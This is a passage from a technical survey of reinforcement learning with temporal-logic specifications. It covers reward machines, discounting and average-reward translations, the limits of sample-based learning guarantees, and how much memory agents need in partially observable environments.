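Giving a reward of 1 for every accepting transition can favour the wrong policy even when the automaton is deterministic and has only one set of accepting transitions. This reward depends on how often accepting transitions occur, but the specification only requires that they keep occurring forever. Suppose one policy always uses an accepting transition at every tenth step, while another has a 1/2 probability of using one at every step and a 1/2 probability of never using one. Their average rewards are 1/10 and 1/2, so the reward favours the second policy, which violates the specification with probability 1/2.

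In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office and earns a reward for each completed round. A dangling electrical wire blocks the passage between two of the rooms. The robot can avoid the wire by retracing its steps, which is a longer route. It can also try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise opens the short route.

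If the four passages are equally long, a safe round takes six passages and a short one takes four. The safe policy therefore completes 1/6 of a round per passage, while the risky policy averages 4/5 · 1/4 = 1/5, even with the possible breakdown. A reward for each round thus favours the risky policy, although only the safe one is certain to keep patrolling.

Hahn and colleagues had already solved this problem in 2018 by reducing the task to reachability. They add a final state t to the product and choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. Whenever the run uses an accepting transition, it moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and continues in the product with probability ζ. The agent maximises the probability of reaching t. To express this as an average reward, the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step in t and 0 elsewhere.

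A run with k accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ. If there are infinitely many, the probability is 1, however rarely they occur. The safe patrol therefore reaches t with probability 1, while a robot that starts by trying to fix the wire reaches t with probability 4/5.

A run with only finitely many accepting transitions should count as a failure, but it may still reach t. Taking ζ close to 1 makes this error small. For a pure memoryless policy on the product, let a be the probability that its run is accepting without the added state, and let p(ζ) be the probability of reaching t. Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps traversing. Since 1 − ζᵏ is at most k(1 − ζ), we have

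a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

There are finitely many pure memoryless policies. Let δ be the gap between the highest value of a and the next highest, and let f_max be the largest f. If (1 − ζ)f_max is less than δ, the error is too small for a suboptimal policy to reach t with as high a probability as an optimal one. This proves the theorem of Hahn and colleagues that there is a threshold ζ′ < 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any pure memoryless policy that maximises the probability of reaching t is optimal for the specification.

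If some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works. A policy that might end up among states without accepting transitions has a positive probability of never reaching t, so it cannot be optimal.

In other cases the threshold matters. Suppose the agent can choose between a route with 20 accepting transitions followed by certain failure, and a route with none at first that then leads with probability 1/2 to an accepting loop and otherwise to failure. The agent reaches t with probability 1 − ζ²⁰ on the first route and 1/2 on the second, so it prefers the first if ζ is below about 0.966. The bound in the proof requires ζ above 0.975. If the first route had more accepting transitions, ζ would have to be closer to 1, and a learner doesn't know in advance how many there are.

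The designer can obtain the same values without adding a state by giving a reward of 1 − ζ for each accepting transition and multiplying all later rewards by ζ. An infinite series of accepting transitions then yields a total reward of (1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + ζ² + …) = 1. Unlike ordinary discounting, this method reduces later rewards only after accepting transitions, so waiting between them does not lower the total.

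Because waiting does not reduce the reward, an action that makes no progress can have the same value as one that does, as in the reachability proof. Hahn and colleagues' software, Mungojerrie, avoids this problem by choosing at random among all the actions with the highest value.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs rewards. At each step, it reads the latest label or transition, which together with its current state determines its next state and the reward. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines to reinforcement learning in 2018. The automaton for check before release becomes a reward machine if it outputs a reward of 1 for each accepting transition.

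In the product of an MDP and a reward machine, the reward is Markov. Some pure memoryless policy is therefore optimal on the product for discounted or average rewards. The agent can follow this policy in the original environment by using the machine's states as memory. For the history-dependent reward that expresses the consent rule, the machine only has to store one bit.

Designers can write a reward machine directly or generate it from a formula. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) uses a temporal logic for finite runs in which basic statements can be conditions on numbers and other data. For a warehouse robot that must pick up a box and then deliver it, the first condition might be that the robot is within a given distance of the box and that the box has the right identification number and weighs less than 10. A general-purpose solver checks such conditions at each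 step, so the designer doesn't have to program a separate detector for each task. Olivieri and colleagues restrict the logic to formulas that they can translate into a finite automaton. The robot's state may contain real numbers, but the reward machine only has to track the robot's progress through the formula.

A reward machine supplies memory, but its reward doesn't necessarily favour the intended policy. The office robot's reward machine tracks its progress through the round, yet the reward still favours the risky repair. In 2023, Hahn and colleagues proposed marking some of the machine's transitions as accepting. The agent first maximises the probability of using these transitions infinitely often, and only then the discounted reward. If the transitions that complete a round are marked as accepting, the robot avoids the wire.

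### Rewards for unknown probabilities

A designer usually has to choose the reward before anyone knows the transition probabilities, so Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, study translations that use only the states, actions, labels and automaton. A translation preserves optimality if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the resulting reward is also optimal for the specification. Le and colleagues recall that no translation into discounted rewards preserves optimality. The suitable discount factor depends on the unknown probabilities, just as the threshold for ζ does. They ask whether a translation into average rewards can preserve optimality.

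Some temporal specifications cannot be turned into a Markov reward on the original states. Suppose a car at a crossroads can wait or drive to a petrol station, whose only road leads back to the crossroads. The specification is "visit the petrol station exactly once". A car that satisfies it must eventually wait at the crossroads forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for waiting. A car that always waits earns the same average but never visits the station, so any reward that makes the successful policies optimal also makes this failing policy optimal.

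This specification needs memory. If a memoryless car has a positive probability of driving to the station each time it is at the crossroads, it visits the station infinitely often with probability 1, and otherwise it never goes there. So every memoryless policy, pure or randomised, succeeds with probability 0, while one bit of memory is enough to succeed with certainty. The general theorem about Markov rewards covers this case and rules out discounted rewards as well. The counterexample holds even if the designer knows all the probabilities, but it doesn't show that a specification that doesn't need memory could cause the same problem.

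Le and colleagues give a second counterexample, in which the specification requires no memory. An agent must visit charging stations infinitely often. With probability p₁, action a takes the agent to a station where it can stay forever, and otherwise to a dead end. Action b leaves the agent where it is with probability p₂, and otherwise takes it on a short trip to another station and back. If both probabilities are 1, an agent that always chooses b never reaches a station, so the reward for staying at the first station must exceed the reward for a step on which b leaves the agent where it is.

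Let p₁ and p₂ be slightly below 1. Always choosing b is then certain to succeed, because the agent keeps making trips to the other station. Choosing a may lead to the dead end. But the trips are so rare that the average reward for b is close to the reward for staying put, so the reward still favours a. The Markov reward fails here because it has to work for all transition probabilities at once, not because the agent lacks memory.

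A reward machine can solve both problems. Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. This is enough to find the end components of the product in which the agent can satisfy the specification. Le and colleagues select smaller end components with exactly one prescribed action in each state, because an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step in an original component might stay in a part of it that contains no accepting state. An agent that follows the prescribed actions visits every state of the smaller component infinitely often with probability 1.

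Their machine gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent is in a selected component and follows the prescribed actions. If the agent deviates, the reward is 0 from then on. Every run then has an average reward of either 0 or 1, so the expected average is a probability and the frequency of accepting transitions no longer matters. The construction uses a deterministic Rabin automaton, but the designer doesn't have to choose one of its pairs, because the selection can include components for all of them. The machine needs only one state more than the automaton.

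If the designer doesn't even know which transitions are possible, the machine records every transition seen in the product and uses this record to select components. When a new transition occurs, the machine can start giving reward again after an earlier deviation. A policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the specification, and the best achievable values of the two are equal. A policy within ε of the best average reward is therefore also within ε of the best probability.

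The record makes the number of machine states exponential in the size of the product. But only the reward requires this extra memory. Some optimal policy still chooses its actions from the environment state and the automaton state alone. The machine also has to read the environment's transitions. Le and colleagues cite an earlier result that no translation preserves optimality if the machine reads only labels.

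### Learning without restarts

Many learning methods restart the environment regularly, which may not be possible for a machine that runs continuously. The method of Kazemi and colleagues learns from a single uninterrupted run with average rewards. It assumes that the agent can get from any environment state to any other, and that the specification is an absolute liveness property, meaning that an acceptable sequence stays acceptable whatever finite sequence is added before it.

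The product may lack connections that the environment has. For "finally always a, or finally always not a", the automaton must follow one alternative and can never switch. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state. Their reward machine gives a reward of 1 for accepting transitions, a negative reward c for resets and 0 for everything else. Because the specification is an absolute liveness property, a run satisfies it whenever the part after the last reset does. Finitely many resets therefore cannot make an unacceptable run look acceptable.

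The penalty must be large enough that the agent eventually stops resetting. Let p_min be a lower bound on the long-run frequency of resets among the pure memoryless policies that keep resetting. If c is below −1/p_min, each of these policies has a negative average reward, whereas an agent that never resets earns at least 0. An optimal pure memoryless policy therefore resets only finitely often. If accepting transitions are possible, it uses them infinitely often with probability 1. The frequency of accepting transitions causes no problem here, because the agent can always get from a worse part of the product to a better one and never has to risk permanent failure.

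This guarantee covers only memoryless policies on the product. Suppose the specification is FG a and the agent can move freely between an a-state and another state. An agent that keeps leaving the a-state after longer and longer stays, and resets each time, violates the specification but has the same average reward as one that stays there forever.

The method cannot handle safety properties, apart from the trivial one, because a run can violate them permanently within finitely many steps. Kazemi and colleagues point out that replacing any satisfiable specification φ with Fφ, "φ holds from some point on", gives an absolute liveness property. For check before release, however, Fφ requires only a check at some point and a release later, so it no longer forbids a release before the first check.

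Kazemi and colleagues also consider an agent that must satisfy a specification and then earn as much average reward as possible. This combination can require infinite memory even if neither task needs any memory on its own. In their example, the agent must visit an a-state infinitely often but earns 1 per step only for staying in another state. It can satisfy the specification and still average 1 by visiting the a-state ever more rarely. With finite memory, it has to visit the a-state at some fixed positive rate. If it stays for k rewarded steps between visits, its average is k/(k + 2), so an average of 0.99 requires k = 198.

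Their reward machine uses chance instead of counting these steps. It has an extra bit that is normally 0, and at every step it sets the bit to 1 with a small probability β. While the bit is 1, the agent receives a penalty at each step until it uses an accepting transition, which resets the bit to 0. With a smaller β, the bit is set to 1 less often, so the agent's average reward can get as close to the optimum as the designer wants.

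### Rules with deadlines

Signal temporal logic describes real-valued measurements and puts time limits on events, as in "after leaving the target area, return within one second". An agent that follows this rule has to know how long ago it left. A finite counter would be enough if time passed in whole steps, but a finite automaton cannot store that time exactly when the time between observations can be any real number.

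*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) extends reward machines with clocks. When a new deadline starts, the machine creates another copy of the automaton with its own clock set to 0. The agent sees the environment's state and a list of all the copies and their clock values, which makes the reward Markov. The reward follows the same idea as the method with ζ: the machine gives a reward of up to r per step, depending on how much of its total weight is on copies in accepting states, and a discount factor of 1 − r limits the total to 1.

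Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected total reward of 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1. A lower total guarantees much less, because an agent that misses a deadline loses only the share of the reward attached to that copy and can keep earning rewards from the others after violating the rule.

The list of clocks can grow without limit, so Bozkurt and colleagues fix its capacity, at 50 entries in their experiments, and discard new entries when it is full. The agent loses the reward attached to the discarded entries, so the machine never gives the full total after dropping a deadline. Bozkurt and colleagues call finite memory capacity a fundamental limitation of the approach and warn that it can become a bottleneck when a specification creates many simultaneous deadlines. As a remedy, they suggest storing intervals that combine several related entries.

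How much this could save depends on the rule. For "return within one second", a single clock is enough, because returning in time for the earliest open deadline also meets all the later ones. But if the agent must answer every request exactly five seconds after it arrives, and at no other time, it has to remember the arrival time of each request from the last five seconds. If there is no limit on how many requests can arrive in that time, no fixed number of clocks is enough.

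## Does learning find the policy that the theory promises?

An agent that can see the state of a suitable automaton always has an optimal policy that needs no further memory. A learner still has to find that policy without knowing the transition probabilities, usually by maximising a substitute reward, so it can fail for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Discounting favours speed

Suppose an agent only has to reach a goal, which never requires memory. One action takes it down a corridor that reaches the goal with certainty in 100 steps. Another takes a shortcut that reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The corridor is the better choice because it always reaches the goal. But if the agent learns from a reward of 1 at the goal, with a discount factor of λ = 0.99, the corridor is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and the shortcut 0.9 · 0.99 ≈ 0.89. The optimal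 policy for this reward is therefore to take the shortcut, and more training won't correct that.

The corridor is worth more only if λ¹⁰⁰ > 0.9λ, which requires a discount factor λ above about 0.9989. For a corridor of 1,000 steps, λ must exceed about 0.9999.

The designer can't determine a safe discount factor by counting the states. The corridor can be replaced with an action that reaches the goal with probability p at each attempt and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An agent that keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually, and its policy has discounted value pλ/(1 − (1 − p)λ). This beats the gamble only if 1 − λ is below p/(9(1 − p)). For p = 0.01 the threshold for λ is again about 0.9989, but for p = 0.0001 it is about 0.99999. The designer doesn't know p, and no fixed factor below 1 is large enough for every p.

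A cleverer reward cannot solve this problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives an environment with four states in which every discounted reward fails for some transition probabilities, even if the reward may depend on the whole history. One action leads to the goal, and the other leads to a waiting room. If the agent can never leave the waiting room, the reward must favour the first action by some positive margin. A very small change in the probabilities can make the first action occasionally lead to a dead end and let the agent eventually get from the waiting room to the goal. Waiting is then the only way to succeed with certainty, but the reward still favours the first action, because the discounted sum depends mainly on the early steps, which have hardly changed.

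Designers often respond by choosing a discount factor very close to 1, but Kazemi and colleagues warn that this makes learning slow and unstable. When an algorithm solves the Bellman equation by repeated substitution, reducing the error a hundredfold can take about 460 rounds for λ = 0.99 and 4,600 for λ = 0.999. The values of good and bad actions also get closer together. With λ = 0.999, the corridor is worth about 0.905 and the gamble 0.899, so a neural network that estimates these values must be very accurate to rank them correctly.

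### What finitely many samples can guarantee

Users of a learning algorithm want to know how much training is enough. In the standard guarantee, the user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The number of samples may depend only on 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and must grow at most polynomially in them. Researchers call this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, and algorithms for discounted rewards achieve it.

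Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL specification has a learner with this guarantee if and only if the specification is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of every run decide whether the run satisfies it. "A check within the first 20 steps" is finitary. "Eventually a check", "never an alarm" and the other rules in the earlier table of common patterns are not.

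The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart, in which the agent starts in state g and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to state h with probability p, and action 2 leads to state q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. The agent can never leave h or q. The specification is F h, so in each environment the agent is certain to succeed if it keeps choosing one action and certain to fail if it keeps choosing the other.

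Until the learner observes an exit from g, its samples look the same in both environments. No policy is close to optimal in both, so for at least one of them the learner's chance of returning a good policy is at most 1/2. The probability of observing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the probability of failure below δ in both environments, the learner therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

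For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p = 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

The same two environments work for "never q". For any other non-finitary specification, Yang and colleagues show how to choose labels, and if necessary replace the three states with chains and cycles, so that the agent satisfies the specification exactly when it leaves through the exit to h. For "infinitely many checks", giving the label "check" to g and h but not to q is enough.

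Memory doesn't help the learner here. The theorem covers learners that return policies with unlimited memory, and even learners that can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state. Conversely, a specification can need memory and still be learnable with a guarantee. "A release within ten steps, and none before a check" is finitary, although an agent at the hub needs one bit of memory to satisfy it. For such specifications, Yang and colleagues add the agent's progress to the state and then use a known algorithm for rewards over a fixed number of steps. Whether a specification needs memory therefore doesn't determine whether it can be learned from finitely many samples.

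Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on environments of this kind, including the one by Hahn and colleagues that adds a final state to the product. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and used up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the probability of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. A user who doesn't know p therefore cannot tell how likely the learner is to have found such a policy after a given number of samples.

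### Learning to avoid an accident

Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for safety properties, but with a different kind of guarantee. Their learner returns a new policy after every step, and with high probability at most N of these policies may be bad, where N must not depend on the transition probabilities.

In the proof, the agent starts in one room and can stay there or move permanently to another. One room is perfectly safe, and the other has a tiny probability of an accident at each step. The starting room is the safe one in the first environment and the dangerous one in the second, so no policy is good in both. If the risk is small enough, the learner will probably see no accident in its first 2N + 1 steps, in which case it behaves the same way in both environments. Each of its first 2N + 1 policies is bad in at least one environment, so more than N of them are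 bad in one of the two. If N is a million, a risk of one in twenty million per step is small enough.

In these environments, only an accident can reveal which room is dangerous. A learner with no prior knowledge therefore has to violate the specification before it can know how to satisfy it. The theorems about optimal policies describe only the policy that the agent follows after learning, so they don't cover these violations.

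A small error in an estimated probability can have a large effect over an infinite run. A risk of 0.0001 per step is easy to miss in a sample, yet it makes an accident certain if the agent stays in the room forever. Discounted rewards are less sensitive to such errors because the distant future hardly counts. Alur and colleagues proved that a designer cannot in general get this lower sensitivity for a safety property by translating it into a discounted reward. If the translation simulates at most one step of the environment at a time, policies that are nearly optimal for the reward are not always nearly optimal for the safety property.

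A designer can still fix a discount factor, or the parameter ζ in the method of Hahn and colleagues, and have the agent learn the resulting substitute task. Yang and colleagues conjecture that such tasks can be learned from finitely many samples. That guarantee would cover only the substitute task, so the agent might still gamble where it should take the corridor.

### Learning in the limit

A weaker requirement is that the learner eventually returns only optimal policies, with no bound on how long this takes. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm can do this for all LTL specifications. Le and colleagues solved the problem in 2024 for all omega-regular specifications. Their reward machine turns the specification into an average reward, so they only had to show that a learner can find an optimal policy for such a reward.

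The algorithm works in rounds. In round k, it runs a learner for discounted rewards with discount factor 1 − 1/k, permitted error 1/k and failure probability 1/k². The discount factor rises towards 1, so no one needs to know in advance how large it must be.

This works because there are only finitely many pure memoryless policies on the product of the environment and the reward machine. If a policy's average reward is Δ below the best, its discounted sum in round k is roughly kΔ below the best. This gap grows while the permitted error shrinks, so from some round on, every successful call returns an optimal policy. The expected number of failed calls is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many calls fail and all policies after a certain round are optimal.

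If the agent in the corridor example receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal, the discount factor is large enough from round 941 onwards. An engineer who stopped after 900 rounds would get the gambling policy without any warning, because the algorithm cannot detect whether the discount factor is large enough yet. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot bound the learning time. Their general reward machine also has exponentially many states, so the result shows that learning in the limit is possible but does not provide a practical method for large environments.

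### Guarantees under extra assumptions

The argument with two environments fails if the learner knows a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities. Suppose every possible transition has probability at least 0.01. If an action has an exit, the chance that 459 attempts all miss it is below 1%, so after 459 attempts without an exit the learner can be fairly confident that there is none.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) bases its guarantee on a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed memoryless policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and whose states it keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps after which the run has visited every state in such a set at least twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest of these numbers over all pure memoryless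 policies. A run of length T therefore usually shows what the agent would keep doing forever. In the two environments with exits from g, T is about 2,300 for p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1.

Their algorithm receives T as an input and keeps a model of the product MDP. Until it has tried an action in a given state often enough, it assumes that this action leads to certain success. It then repeats three steps:

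1. Compute an optimal memoryless policy for the current model.
2. Follow this policy for T steps from the start.
3. Update the model with the observed transitions.

The optimistic assumption makes untested actions look attractive, so the agent explores them. The algorithm stops when it has enough data on every action that the current policy can take within T steps. Perez and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy is within 6ε of optimal, and that the number of samples is polynomial in T, the size of the product, 1/ε and 1/δ.

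A lower bound p_min on the positive transition probabilities also gives an upper bound on T:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

This bound can be too large to use. With only ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 600 billion steps. The true recurrence time may be much shorter, but using a shorter bound would require knowing in advance that it holds.

Other prior knowledge can help. In 2014, Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu gave an algorithm for learners that know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In the two environments with exits, a learner with this knowledge would identify the right action immediately. Pranav Ashok and colleagues took a different approach in 2019. Their algorithm runs for a set time and then returns a policy with a bound on its error. In the worst case this bound is 1, which gives the user no information.

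A lower bound on probabilities is easiest to justify in a simulator, where a programmer has chosen them. For a physical machine, engineers would need a bound that also covers the rarest faults, whose probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

### Learning without restarts in practice

The impossibility results concern the worst case, and learners often do well on ordinary test problems. Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with two discounting methods, the one by Hahn and colleagues and a 2020 method by Alper Kamil Bozkurt and colleagues that uses different discount factors in different states. All three ran on the product, so every agent could see the automaton's state.

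In the first experiment, each agent had to learn from one uninterrupted run. Kazemi and colleagues sampled 200 combinations of settings, such as learning rates and discount factors, for each method and task, and trained for 10 million steps with each. On many tasks, every policy that the two discounted methods learned satisfied the specification with probability 0. The average-reward method had at least some combinations on every task that produced a policy satisfying the specification with probability 1. The discounted methods probably did worse because they lack the reset action, so an early mistake can leave the agent stuck in one part of the product.

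In the second experiment, Kazemi and colleagues let the two discounted methods restart, while the average-reward method still had to learn without restarts. They tuned all three by hand. A model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of success, confirmed that the learned policies were optimal. The average-reward method was the fastest on three of the ten tasks and tied for fastest on a fourth. On a small grid world with 16 states, it took 1 second, against 20 and 10 seconds for the others. On a larger one with 1,296 states, it took 16 seconds and the others took about 3. The largest product had 15,426 states. Learners can therefore find the promised policy in environments of this size, but someone had to choose suitable settings for each task.

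In seven tasks, the agent had to satisfy a specification and then earn as much average reward as possible. It satisfied the specification with probability 1 in all seven. In a two-state task called "infmem", it earned an average reward of 0.999, close to the promised optimum of 1, which finite memory may not reach exactly.

### Planning with and without the automaton state

In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) trained agents that learn a model of the environment. Each agent maintains a belief, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities, and updates it after every step. To choose an action, the agent samples environments from this belief and simulates possible futures in a search tree. Each node of the tree contains an environment state, a belief and an automaton state.

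Most of the tests used a slippery 10 × 10 grid with four actions. The baseline was LCRL, a method by Hosein Hasanbeig and colleagues that learns without a model but also uses the automaton state. The table gives the average results and the number of training episodes each method needed.

| Task | Bayes-adaptive learner | LCRL | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one goal | 99.33% | 98.11% | 200 and 200 |
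| Reach two goals in order, and never enter an unsafe cell | 99.41% | 96.78% | 75 and 125 |
| Reach three goals in order | 99.81% | 99.50% | 75 and 125 |
| Visit two goals again and again | 4.54 rounds | 3.94 rounds | 300 and 400 |

The main advantage of the Bayes-adaptive learner is that it needs fewer episodes. The second task is the only one on which the difference in success is clearly larger than the variation that Hau and Abate report. In two further tasks, both about balancing a pole on a cart, the two methods achieved the maximum score, but the Bayes-adaptive learner again needed fewer episodes.

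Both methods learn partly by making mistakes. On the task with unsafe cells, the Bayes-adaptive agent violated the specification about 21.5 times on average during 40 training episodes. Hau and Abate added a check before each action, so that the agent took its second choice if the learned model gave too high a probability of an immediate violation. The check reduced the average to 18.7, but made no difference in the first ten episodes, when the agent had little experience to base its model on.

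For two of the tasks, Hau and Abate also tried a standard planner whose search tree leaves out the automaton state. This planner still uses the belief about the grid but doesn't track how much of the task the agent has completed. After the same number of training episodes, it reached three goals in order in 7.84% of tests, compared with 99.81% for the planner with the automaton state. When the task was to visit two goals repeatedly, it completed 0.08 rounds, while the planner with the automaton state completed 4.54.

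These differences suggest that the automaton state is very useful in practice, but they don't show that an agent without it could never learn the tasks. In another experiment, Hau and Abate kept the automaton state but removed the extra rewards for intermediate progress. After 75 episodes, that agent reached the three goals in only 5.67% of tests, less often than the planner without the automaton state. By episode 175, it had caught up. Hau and Abate don't report results for the planner without the automaton state after more training.

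The theory doesn't imply certain failure on this grid either. Both specifications need memory in some MDPs, but if the agent can get from every cell to every other, it can satisfy both with probability 1 by wandering at random, because it will eventually reach the goals in whatever order is required. Wandering is slow and a test must end after finitely many steps, so the scores partly measure how quickly the agent completes its task. The desk with the two records would be a clearer test, because an agent that sees neither the automaton state nor any other record of the consent succeeds there with probability 1/2, however long it trains.

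## Where does a learned agent keep its memory, and what if it sees only part of the state?

So far, the agent has seen the environment's full state. It needed memory only for facts that matter to the specification, such as which record has consent. Real sensors and databases usually show less, so an agent may also need memory to work out which state it is in. Even avoiding a bad state can then require memory, though it never does when the agent sees the full state.

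### Seeing only part of the state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with a set of observations and a function that assigns one observation to each state. After each step, the agent receives the new state's observation instead of the state itself. Its policy maps the sequence of past observations and actions to a distribution over actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the latest observation, so it uses the same distribution over actions in any two states with the same observation.

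Suppose a robot moves between two platforms that look the same to its camera. It starts on the west platform and has to move at every step. Moving east from the west platform takes it to the east one, but moving east again takes it over the edge. Likewise, moving west is safe only from the east platform. The specification is "never fall".

With one bit of memory, the robot alternates between the two moves and never falls. Without memory, it goes east with some fixed probability p. It survives its first two moves with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, and the same holds for every later pair of moves. Its probability of surviving 2n moves is therefore at most (1/4)ⁿ, so it eventually falls with probability 1.

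The robot's observation on the platforms is not enough to predict whether it will fall, whereas the state at the desk with the two records was enough to predict the result of each action.

This missing information also affects how much reward an agent can earn. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every move that ends on a platform, with a discount factor of 0.99. A robot that alternates earns 100, while a memoryless one earns less than 1.2 in expectation, whatever p is. The theorem that every Markov reward has an optimal memoryless policy therefore requires the agent to see the full state. Partial observability can give a reward-trained agent a reason to remember, but only facts that help it earn the reward.

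### How much memory is enough under partial observation

In *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) determined how much memory an agent needs to satisfy a specification with probability 1, or with positive probability.

To avoid bad states with probability 1, the agent can keep track of the set of states it might be in. After each action, it collects all possible successors of the states in this set and keeps those that match the new observation. It then chooses an action that is safe in every state in the set. An environment with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so the agent needs at most that many memory states.

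The set of possible states contains too little information if the goal is only a positive probability of staying safe. For example, a run may reach a state where it stays safe forever, or one that looks the same but can still lead to a bad state. An agent that tracks only the set of these two states can never rule out a later accident, although it may already be safe for good. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore look for a state from which the agent could stay safe with certainty. The agent tries to reach that state with positive probability and then acts as if it had arrived.

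They also prove that exponential memory can be necessary. In their example, the agent has to reach a goal and is placed at random in one of n loops, whose lengths are the first n prime numbers. All states look the same to the agent. At each step, it can move to the next state of its loop or press a button. Pressing the button in the last state of a loop leads to the goal, and pressing it anywhere else leads to permanent failure.

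The agent doesn't know which loop it is in, so it can safely press the button only when it would be in the last state whichever loop it was in. The number of steps before this first happens is the product of the loop lengths. Four loops have 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 17 states in total, and the agent has to count to 210. Ten loops have 129 states, and it has to count to more than six billion. An agent with fewer memory states returns to an earlier one before it finishes counting, so it either never presses the button or risks pressing it too early. Randomisation doesn't help, because the agent can fail if it has any chance of pressing too early.

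A similar construction works for avoiding a bad state. The agent repeatedly returns to the start, and if it has too little memory, it runs at least a fixed risk of reaching the bad state each time, so it is certain to fail eventually. An agent that counts far enough never fails.

The table gives the memory that is enough in every POMDP and necessary in some.

| Specification | Positive probability | Probability 1 |
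|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | None if the agent randomises, otherwise linear | Exponential |
| Avoid bad states | Exponential | Exponential |
| Büchi: infinitely often | No bound | Exponential |
| Co-Büchi: finally always | Exponential | No bound |
| Parity | No bound | No bound |

For the cases marked "no bound" in the table, earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide whether a suitable policy exists. A computable bound on the memory needed would contradict that result, because a computer could then decide the question by checking all policies up to that size. In general, no algorithm can compute or even approximate the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal.

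The question becomes decidable if the agent may use only finite memory. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) proves this for all parity conditions and shows that exponential memory is then enough. Some agents therefore need infinite memory to satisfy a co-Büchi condition with probability 1. If finite memory were always enough, the algorithm for finite memory would also answer the unrestricted question, which is undecidable.

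### Uncertain probabilities and partial observation

In an MDP, uncertainty about the transition probabilities did not increase the memory that an omega-regular specification requires, provided that the environment chooses the probabilities separately for each state and action. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study the same kind of uncertainty in POMDPs and again treat the environment as an opponent. After each action, the opponent picks one of the extreme distributions that the uncertainty allows, and by randomising it can produce all the distributions in between. They also prove that, conversely, every partially observable stochastic game can be turned into a POMDP with uncertain probabilities.

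Their results concern how hard it is to find a policy. If the environment sees the full state, deciding whether the agent can reach a goal or avoid bad states with probability 1 takes exponential time in the worst case, as it does when the probabilities are known. If the environment also sees only part of the state, it is not known whether any algorithm can decide if the agent can reach a goal with probability 1. An ordinary POMDP is the special case in which the probabilities are known, so an agent facing uncertain probabilities needs at least as much memory as the table lists.

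### Memory in the observation

If a memoryless agent lacks information it needs, a designer can add that information to its observation. For example, the first deep-learning agents that played Atari video games received the last four screen images at once, which showed which way a ball was moving.

Stacking k observations is enough if the last k always contain the fact the agent needs. The consent label appears one step before the desk, so two observations are enough. If a corridor with ten rooms lies between the consent and the desk, the agent needs twelve. No fixed k works for corridors of every length, although one bit of memory does. On the platforms, stacking camera images doesn't help in the long run because they are all the same. The observation would have to include the robot's last move.

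Adding the state of a suitable automaton to the observation gives a stronger guarantee, since some memoryless policy is then optimal however long ago the relevant event happened. But the agent must also see the full environment state. For "never fall", the automaton only records whether the robot has already fallen, which doesn't help the robot choose a move. The program that runs the automaton must also detect the relevant events. It cannot record consent that a customer gave on paper if nobody enters it into the system.

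### Memory in the policy

A recurrent neural network stores its memory as a list of numbers. At each step, it updates them from their previous values and the new observation, and uses them to choose an action. This is in effect a finite-memory policy whose update rule is learned in training. A large enough recurrent network can implement any finite automaton, so it can represent the policies guaranteed by the theorems.

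Whether training finds such a policy depends partly on the reward. At the desk, remembering the consent helps only if the reward depends on which consent came first. Even then, the network gains nothing until it both stores the consent and acts on what it stored. Le and colleagues' theorem about learning in the limit doesn't cover this case, because their learner sees the state of the reward machine and doesn't have to create its own memory.

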